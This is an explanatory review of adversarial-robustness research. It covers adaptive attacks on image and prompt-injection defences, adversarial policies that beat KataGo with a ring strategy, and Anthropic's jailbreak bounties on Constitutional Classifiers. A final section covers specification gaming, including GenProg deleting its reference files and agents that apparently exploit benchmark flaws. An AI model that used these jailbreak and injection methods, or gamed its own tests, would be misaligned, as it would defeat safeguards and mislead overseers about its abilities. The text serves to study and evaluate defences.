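Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen recent defences and broke all of them with existing tools. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but they didn't choose them for being easy to break. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth never replied.

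Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs a different attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* by giving language model agents the code of published defences. The best agent broke 11 of 51 real implementations. Another broke only 6 of the 51, but 18 of 24 versions that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises. Disorganised research code stopped the agents more often than the defences did. The agents used models from early 2025, which are now far behind the best.

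### One minus sign

In his talk, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence just published at IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference. The defended classifier labelled 92% of unaltered pictures correctly. When he ran the designers' own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the sample he used. An attack shouldn't improve a classifier, so he reversed its direction by changing α to −α in the formula above. This one-character change to the evaluation code reduced accuracy to 5%.

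He didn't name the defence, but it was evidently Sabre, the subject of Carlini (2024), *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*. Reviewers could have seen that something was wrong from the Sabre paper, which reported about 93% accuracy even when the attacker could change every pixel by half its full range. Such an attacker can turn any picture plain grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing.

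Carlini traced the first problem to a line of code that replaced a useful gradient with a worse one. When he corrected the line, accuracy fell to 0%. The designers revised their code three times, and each time he broke the version for colour photographs by changing one line. The last change was the minus sign, although he didn't establish why that version's gradients pointed the wrong way.

The designers replied that Sabre filters a picture more strongly when it detects more noise, which might explain why accuracy rose under attack. They accepted the argument about grey pictures in theory, but said that an attack method might not find such a change. In saying this they conceded the main point, because an attack that misses a change known to exist is too weak to test the defence. They had also understood "adaptive" to mean picking the best of several existing attacks for each picture.

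Carlini also looked at the field's best work, since one bad paper doesn't show that a field has failed. He plotted the highest accuracy under attack achieved on a standard set of small photographs. In 2020 accuracy seemed to be improving steadily, and extending the trend suggested it would reach about 90% by the time of his talk. Instead, it levelled off, even though researchers had written some 9,000 papers on adversarial examples. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, also describe the problem as largely unsolved.

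### Defences for language models

Carlini warned the alignment researchers that their own defences would be harder to judge. An image classifier only has to give the altered picture the same label as the original, whereas a chatbot might have to never explain how to build a bomb. An automatic search for failures would need a function that returns 1 if a reply contains such an explanation and 0 otherwise, and Carlini doesn't know how to write one. The search would also need a score that improves gradually as the attacker gets closer, but text is made of separate tokens that can't change by a tiny amount.

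Researchers use substitutes, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help. If a search fails to produce that opening, some other wording might still succeed. Carlini said he could judge an image defence in two days, but didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model. He accepted that a good defence might be easier to build for text, which offers far fewer possible inputs than pixels, but he was more worried that nobody could tell whether it worked.

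Researchers often ask another language model to judge the replies. Rando and colleagues point out that attackers can fool the judge too. If a defence filters replies with a model much like the judge, it can score almost perfectly because the judge misses the same harmful replies as the filter. The goal is clearer for prompt injection, because a program can check whether an agent sent the email an attacker wanted. Carlini's warning therefore applies most strongly to harmful replies.

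*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get around a model's safeguards. Most of the papers that proposed these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one defence, which trained the model on known attacks, 2% of a fixed set of attacks had succeeded, compared with 96% for an adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

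Tests in 2026 found the same gap, though its size varied. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on one small model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes nine setups in which a model had to keep secrets from an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each reply before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. However, a program can check for a known secret much more easily than for harmful advice.

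By the autumn of 2026, fixed attacks no longer worked on the leading models, and attacks from a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested whether developers had solved the problem. They gave sixteen AI agents up to 320 attempts in total to make a target model take an action unrelated to its user's request. The agents saw the result of each attempt and shared notes.

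Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attack in all 100 scenarios when weaker Gemini models ran it for 150 attempts. When the attackers also used Argon, it resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66 after all 320. Three leading models with public weights each resisted in only one. A test with only the weaker attackers would have made Argon look invulnerable, much as poor gradients did for image classifiers. The results also weaken the 2020 claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

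These results don't show how often an attack on Google's products would succeed, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the model. The requested actions were also mostly harmless, and a model might refuse a harmful one for other reasons. In a smaller comparison with those defences on, a version of their method succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against an older Gemini model.

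### Rules for testing a defence

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) collected the field's advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Designers of a defence should state a threat model, assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and then try as hard as they can to break it. They should also release their code and trained model so that others can try. An attacker who claims to have broken a defence must stay within its stated threat model.

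Several of the rules are checks on the attack itself:

- Many small steps should work at least as well as one large step.
- A looser size limit should make the attack succeed more often, and with no limit it should always succeed.
- An attacker who can see the weights should do better than one who can't, and better than random noise.

If a result breaks one of these rules, the attack is probably faulty. Sabre's published results broke at least the first two.

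Designers should also combine attacks picture by picture. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half the test pictures and a second fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them for each picture reduces accuracy to 0%.

The 2019 guide warns that a useless defence could pass every check, so the list can't replace thinking about the particular defence. For language models, Nasr and colleagues add that designers should include human attackers and distrust automatic judges. Some designers now report failed attacks more carefully. *RAISED* (2026) describes an adaptive attack on its own defence. For most setups the attack's score never rose above zero, so the search had nothing to improve on, and the paper does not treat this as evidence that the defence is robust.

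### Whether the attacker is realistic

Some researchers object that these rules assume an attacker nobody will meet in practice. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but found the subject "futuristic" and had no tools for dealing with it. The abstract of *How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 ICML workshop talk, says that research on language models focuses too much on attackers with advanced optimisation methods and has mostly ignored people who get harmful answers through a longer conversation, which is far more common. Carlini himself says that no real attacker is going to make a classifier label a cat as guacamole, and that defending against someone with full access to the model and control of every pixel may have been too hard a problem to set.

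The usual threat model for image classifiers assumes an attacker who has the model's weights and must keep changes to the image invisible. Few real attackers fit either assumption. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the threat model matches real threats poorly, but defended it as a problem precise enough to measure progress on. They also argued that a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. Testing against a determined adversary also gives an estimate of the worst case, whatever causes the failure.

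This argument justifies the threat model for scientific study, but it doesn't establish how much a company should spend on protection. The 2019 guide says that if attacks are unlikely and mistakes do little harm, a defence may not be worth even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. Rando and colleagues therefore want each paper to state whether it studies a real security risk or a simplified scientific problem.

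The objection is weaker for AI agents. The attackers in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment never saw Argon's weights or private reasoning, and needed at most 320 attempts. They needed to see how the target responded to each attempt, but a real attacker could get much of that feedback by practising on their own copy of the same assistant.

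## Beating superhuman Go programs

Practising on a copy of the target works especially well in a board game, because the result of each game shows whether the attack succeeded, without a separate judge. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones, removing it from the board, by filling the last empty point next to it. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years, but in 2022 researchers trained an opponent that beats one of them almost every time, even though it loses to beginners.

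### Training the opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and its search uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any human at a little over 128 visits.

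The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights or use its gradients, as attacks on image classifiers often do. During a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The attacker learned in much the same way, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which didn't learn from the games. The attacker trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would have lost every game against the finished program, so Wang and colleagues started it against weak early versions. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version, and later to the strongest version with more and more search.

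Wang and colleagues' first attacker needed only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed when it estimated it was about 135 points ahead. Once the attacker also passed, KataGo lost by 86 points on average, because the rules gave it no credit for areas that still contained enemy stones. Human players would usually agree that those stones were dead and remove them, so some people dismissed the result as a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules, and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play.

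They then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The passing attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against the repaired program, they got a new attacker that won in a different way, and it also beat KataGo without the repair:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
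| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures could easily be off by ten percentage points, since they come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits is far more than anyone would normally use, as it takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later revised this to 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), because they estimated that KataGo's training had used more computing.

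### A ring of stones

KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains how the attacker uses this. The attacker builds a small group that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds KataGo's stones from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but it usually predicts with more than 99% confidence that it will win until just before the attacker captures the ring. In one game analysed by a Go expert on the team, KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189. The expert thought a player with only a few months' experience might have found the right move.

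Such rings are rare in ordinary games, so KataGo's training presumably included few of them. Its main developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that the method fails when a group loops back on itself. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions in which moving or recolouring a stone or two broke the ring but hardly affected the game. The network's internal activity differed most in a few parts of one late layer. The mistake becomes visible there, although it may begin earlier.

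The expert, Kellin Pelrine, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on a popular Go server. Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would practically never lose to anyone.

Other superhuman Go programs had the same weakness as KataGo. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat either program, and the attacker was still predicting its opponents' replies as if it were playing KataGo. People had more success with the strategy. Pelrine used it to beat Leela Zero, and other players used it to beat several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

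The attacker plays Go badly. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 public games it had roughly a beginner's rank. It chose its moves as if these human opponents would reply like KataGo, which may have made it play worse, though Wang and colleagues doubt this made much difference.

So beginners beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats beginners, as in rock-paper-scissors. Rating systems such as Elo can't represent this, because they give each player a single number. If one player is rated d points below another, Elo predicts that the weaker player will win a share of games equal to

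1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is about 1,250 Elo points above the highest rating any human has reached. The Elo formula predicts that a human with that record rating would win about one game in 1,300 and that a beginner would have essentially no chance. The attacker is no better than a beginner, but it wins 97% of the time.

### Three attempted repairs

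In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of games started from positions in which an attacker was building a ring. By the following May, a new version of KataGo using only 32 visits won all 50 games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues, mostly from the nonprofit research institute FAR.AI, tested later versions of this repair and two others. After a year of training on ring positions, KataGo still lost to a new ring attacker and to an attacker that used no ring. Against the second attacker, KataGo gave away two stones for nothing, and a rule against repeating an earlier position stopped it from recapturing. Wu added examples of both attacks to the training, which cut their win rates to 3% and 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another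 ring attacker, which beat the improved version in 75% of games.

An attacker can also exploit the test itself, which is a form of specification gaming. While training the attacker that used no ring, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it had learned to prolong games until they reached the move limit. The training program then scored the unfinished board, so the attacker might have won games it would have lost if play had continued. The stalling stopped after they began counting such games as losses, and later as worse than ordinary losses.

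The second repair alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR.AI's own summary, compares this to the arms race in computer security. KataGo learned to beat nearly every attacker it had already faced, but a newly trained attacker could still beat it.

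For the third repair, they replaced the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and spreads it across the board layer by layer. If this design caused the local method Wu suspected, a transformer might avoid the problem, because it can relate distant points directly. They trained a transformer that played at about the level of a top professional, and it had the same weakness. On a small board, it gave White an 80% chance of winning a position that Black had already won. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate of White's chances fell to 1.7%.

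The table shows the results of new attackers. "Computing" is the total computing used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the computing used to train the defended program.

| Repair | Attack | Computing | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 | Two free stones | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| Example positions, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
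| Example positions, May 2024 | Ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the attacker from those rounds | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer | Ring | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The 467% figure is high because the transformer had little training and its attacker started from the original ring attacker. The extra training for the attack used about 73% as much compute as training the transformer did.

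The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, two separately trained attackers won at most 5% of games once KataGo had 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether further training would have worked, because the original attacker also made little progress for a long time before it suddenly began to win.

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post about the original attack, had asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could remove or an endless supply. The results fall somewhere in between. Most of the reliable new attacks were versions of the ring. A person who understood one version could easily counter the others, but KataGo had to learn each one almost separately.

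The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and later evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that mixes the two designs. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust but still vulnerable. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. This sounds like the ring strategy, but Ke's remarks are not a test of any particular program.

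### Whether a stronger program is safer

A Go program's rating reflects its average results against the opponents it usually meets. Its worst-case reliability depends on the opponent it does worst against, just as an image defence's depends on its result under the strongest permitted attack. Training can greatly raise the average without improving the worst case.

In 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. It describes him winning the second game by ordinary means, with a complicated opening that left less open space and careful play to protect his lead. Shin started two stones ahead, while Pelrine, using the ring, could start nine stones behind.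 This comparison is only approximate because the KataGo versions and playing conditions differed.

Tseng and colleagues at FAR.AI argue that greater ability doesn't by itself make a system reliable in the worst case. They consider Go an unusually easy setting for achieving this reliability. The programs are far better than people, an attacker has few legal moves, and resisting attacks doesn't conflict with playing well. The defenders also knew exactly which weakness to repair. Three reasonable repairs still failed, so the researchers expect the problem to be harder in systems that act in the real world.

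Some of their evidence suggests that a Go program can become more vulnerable as it improves. As the transformer trained, it became stronger but also lost more often to the original ring attacker. The same happened with a convolutional network they trained for comparison. Wang and colleagues found that a very early version of KataGo resisted some later attacks better than its successors did. It seems to have done so by making many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do.

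But greater playing strength did remove cruder weaknesses. A version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random, while the strongest version did much better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found a similar pattern when language models judged chess positions that should have received equal scores. For four kinds of change to the position, the more accurate models were generally more consistent, but every model often gave scores that differed by more than the value of three pawns.

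One reply to FAR.AI is that Go programs are too narrow to tell us much about other systems. Wang and colleagues themselves accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But narrowness limits the defender as well as the attacker. A novice can look at a strange ring of stones and work out that it is in danger, while KataGo has only its network and its search. More general systems might cope better with unfamiliar attacks, though some of the adaptive prompt injections worked even on Gemini 4 Argon.

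More search also helps. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. However, an attacker trained against more search set traps that took longer to close, averaging about 8.4 moves instead of 6.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion.

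Training against a varied population of opponents may be more promising, since it might expose more weaknesses. KataGo mostly plays opponents that are as strong as itself and choose moves in the same way, so its training rarely pushes it to explore strange positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. The difficulty is finding the attacks, because over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

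## A bounty for breaking a chatbot's safeguards

A company that runs a chatbot can pay outsiders to find attacks by offering a bounty for getting past the chatbot's safeguards. Anthropic has run two large searches this way on a defence called Constitutional Classifiers. Nobody met the full challenge during the two months of one search, but somebody did within a week in the other.

### Universal jailbreaks and the classifiers

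An ordinary jailbreak may get past a model's safeguards on only one question. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that works on the vast majority of questions in a domain and produces detailed, specific answers.

Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable help with most of them. If a process has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They took the 60% from their most successful participant and used it in a slightly fuller model. They offer this only as an illustration, since it treats the steps as independent and equally hard.

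The defence adds two language models, trained as classifiers, to the chatbot. One checks what the user sends. The other checks the reply as the chatbot writes it, and after each token estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If that likelihood passes a threshold, the defence stops the reply.

The "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without safety training writes sample questions and answers for each category, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these and on translated and reworded versions. When a new danger appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples.

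### The invited bounty and the public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues describe the invited bounty. Anthropic's web page about the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the results of the public demonstration.

| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Volume | 113 reports | More than 300,000 chats |
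| Task | Ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions about chemical weapons |
| Rule for winning | One jailbreak for all ten, each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's | An automatic grader's approval on all eight, with a larger prize for using one universal jailbreak |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report, $95,000 paid in total | $10,000 and $20,000 for the first to succeed, $55,000 paid in total |
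| Outcome | No universal jailbreak | Four entrants passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |

The estimate of hours spent on the invited bounty comes from usage logs, adjusted using participants' self-reports, and its plausible range is 3,242 to 7,417. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions when the answers needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. When they needed the same detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

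One report seemed to contain answers to all ten questions, but only because the surrounding software had a fault and kept sending text for a while after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers. That is fair for judging the classifiers, but a real attacker could use a failure in any component.

This version of the system was also far too cautious to sell. It refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic.

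In the public demonstration, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, one used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline case, and two used several separate jailbreaks. The figure of 339 participants matches the number who passed the first question, so it probably leaves out people who tried that question and failed.

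The demonstration succeeded in fewer total hours than the invited bounty, so effort alone doesn't explain the difference. Its participants had to get answers to two fewer questions, and an automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough. Most invited participants could submit a report, see which answers had passed and try once more. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no such grader and could check an answer only by following its instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them.

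### The automated test

Sharma and colleagues tested an updated version of the classifiers on about 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations, about 19 in the sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7%.

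The 4.4% is the success rate of a fixed set of attacks, and adaptive attacks have often done much better than fixed ones. Even the 86% depends heavily on how the researchers chose the prompts. When Sharma and colleagues tried a sample of prompts from the invited bounty on a model with safety training but no classifiers, only about 14% succeeded. For the automated test, they had removed prompts that failed even on a model without safety training. They did not filter the bounty prompts this way, and they suspect that many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers.

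### What counted as a success

Neither search could rely on human experts to read every answer. In the invited bounty, one language model listed the key facts in an unguarded model's answers to each question, and another counted how many of them appeared in a participant's answer. The threshold for passing was half the unguarded model's average score. The automated test required an answer to cover only a quarter of the topics, with some other checks, so the same answer could pass one test and fail the other.

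The highest-scoring reports in the invited bounty mostly exploited this grading instead of defeating the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have helped a weapon-maker much less than their scores suggest. This is specification gaming by the people doing the search, whose pay depended on the score. In the demonstration, the grader was Claude itself, which refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader properly would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions.

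Simon Willison, a software developer and writer, objected to the requirement for a single universal jailbreak because he thought one that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. The results of the invited bounty partly support him. Four reports gave an acceptable answer at half detail to even the hardest question, so the participants as a group answered all ten. Sharma and colleagues combined each person's reports, but not those of different people, who in real life could share their methods. They would presumably reply that a non-expert needs one dependable method and can't judge a collection of partial ones.

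People still disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the evidence didn't show a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for jailbreaks that assist hacking, noting that no agreed scale exists. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, how many tasks it works on, and how easily someone could find it and turn it into an attack. A partial jailbreak can score above zero, but any jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero overall.

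The prize money and the deadline also affect what a search finds. Invited participants could collect their reward for answers with half the full detail, so they had little reason to look for better ones. The demonstration's organizers announced cash prizes on the third day, and the first complete success came on the sixth, so a five-day demonstration would have ended without a winner. Nobody can tell whether that success would have happened without the prizes.

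### Comparing attack success rates

Researchers usually summarise such tests with an attack success rate. Despite the name, this is normally the share of harmful requests that an attack got answered, not the share of attempts that worked. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 1%, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but 90 attempts succeed at least once about 60% of the time.

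Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that published comparisons often ignore how many attempts each method gets. One study reported that its method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%, but its method got 392 replies per request and the rival got only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to an older Llama model 50 times each. The model answered 83% of them at least once, close to what the best specialised attack had achieved in another study.

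The requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, in one widely used set, only one of ten questions about political activities clearly broke the policy it was supposed to break.

Errors by the grader can create a difference between two equally safe models. If a model's true rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

(share of harmful answers the grader catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

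Suppose two models each give harmful answers 50% of the time. On one, the grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 60%. On the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, which gives 46%. The grader is right 80% of the time on both models, so its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this difference in its errors.

These errors can be very large. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three models with public weights. One attack ranked first, with a success rate of 96.0%, when the grader only looked for phrases of refusal. It ranked last, with 2.7%, when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one model, most of the replies they examined just repeated the request. They also reversed the order of two other attacks by changing how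 many replies each could use and how one of them searched.

An attack's settings can also affect how often it succeeds. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an attack whose success rate on an older Claude model rose from 24% to 74% when the attack's designers changed one setting.

Better graders would solve part of the problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automatic graders with human judgments and found that three consistently agreed well with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), however, found that graders became unreliable when the attack or the model changed, and that averaging several of them didn't help.

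Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define success precisely, count attempts the same way for every method, and report the grader's accuracy separately for each model and attack. One genuine jailbreak is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, even without these steps.

### Later searches

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe later versions of Anthropic's classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They partly address Willison's objection by also counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", jailbreaks that get answers to more than five of eight questions at half detail. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found one high-risk vulnerability in the newest version and no universal jailbreak. The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic and needed far less extra computing than before.

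An older design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. The newest version's rate is almost four times lower, but it is based on only one discovery in 198,000 attempts. At the older rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none if discoveries were independent. Bounty participants also found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts on an intermediate version, but experts working outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. How much an unsuccessful search proves therefore depends on how likely the searchers were to find a flaw, a point Kaur (2026) makes mathematically in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

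OpenAI has run similar bounties for biological and chemical risks. The *Bio bug bounty*, for ChatGPT agent, and the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) both offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the chatbot to answer ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but cut the questions to five. In July 2026, the *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the prize to $50,000 and made the programme permanent and private. Because the questions and prizes changed between programmes, the number of winners wouldn't show whether the safeguards had improved.

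The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports how long its experts take to find a jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Finding one took 10 minutes for one system and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. Differences in general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

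In 2026, AISI's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched. By contrast, soon after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing, some of it by AISI, had not yet produced one.

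### Security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed company exercises and research papers and found little agreement about what red teaming involves. They accept that it can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to security theatre, a display of protection that does little to protect anyone. They ask for a wider range of evaluations and offer a bank of questions to guide future exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly calls red teaming a small part of the tools needed, and criticises current practice for concentrating on technical flaws in models.

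The most serious parts of this criticism don't apply to Anthropic's two searches, because they addressed a specific danger under stated rules and the company published the successful attempts and the grader's mistakes. Outsiders will find it harder to assess OpenAI's private programme because its participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

But even the published results are easy to misread, because they cover two versions of the system. The version that withstood thousands of hours of human attack refused 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version had an acceptable refusal rate, but only automated attacks had been tried on it when the paper appeared. Sharma and colleagues say this clearly, but a reader who remembers only the two best figures will credit a single system with both.

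## AI agents that exploit flaws in their own tests

Some participants in Anthropic's bounty scored well by exploiting the grader instead of the classifiers. AI agents, language models that can run programs and edit files until they finish a task, also exploit flaws in tests of their own abilities, usually without anyone asking them to. Developers use these tests, called benchmarks, to compare models, and train models on similar ones. Exploitable flaws may therefore mislead people about an agent's abilities, and training on flawed tests may teach later models to look for flaws.

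### Two early examples

Exploiting a flaw in a test to get a high score is a form of specification gaming. Machine learning researchers often call it reward hacking. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, or reward.

Specification gaming is much older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly keep the best-scoring candidates and vary them at random. In one, Karl Sims tried in 1994 to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. Some added a somersault to keep moving. Sims had to change the simulation so that creatures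 finished falling before the measurement began.

GenProg is a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them. In one experiment, it scored each candidate program by how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files, so the scoring program had nothing to compare and gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

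Sims chose a poor measure, because falling is a fast way to move. GenProg's measure was reasonable, but the programs could tamper with the test. In both cases, the algorithm's only information about what the researchers wanted was the score.

### METR's tests of o3

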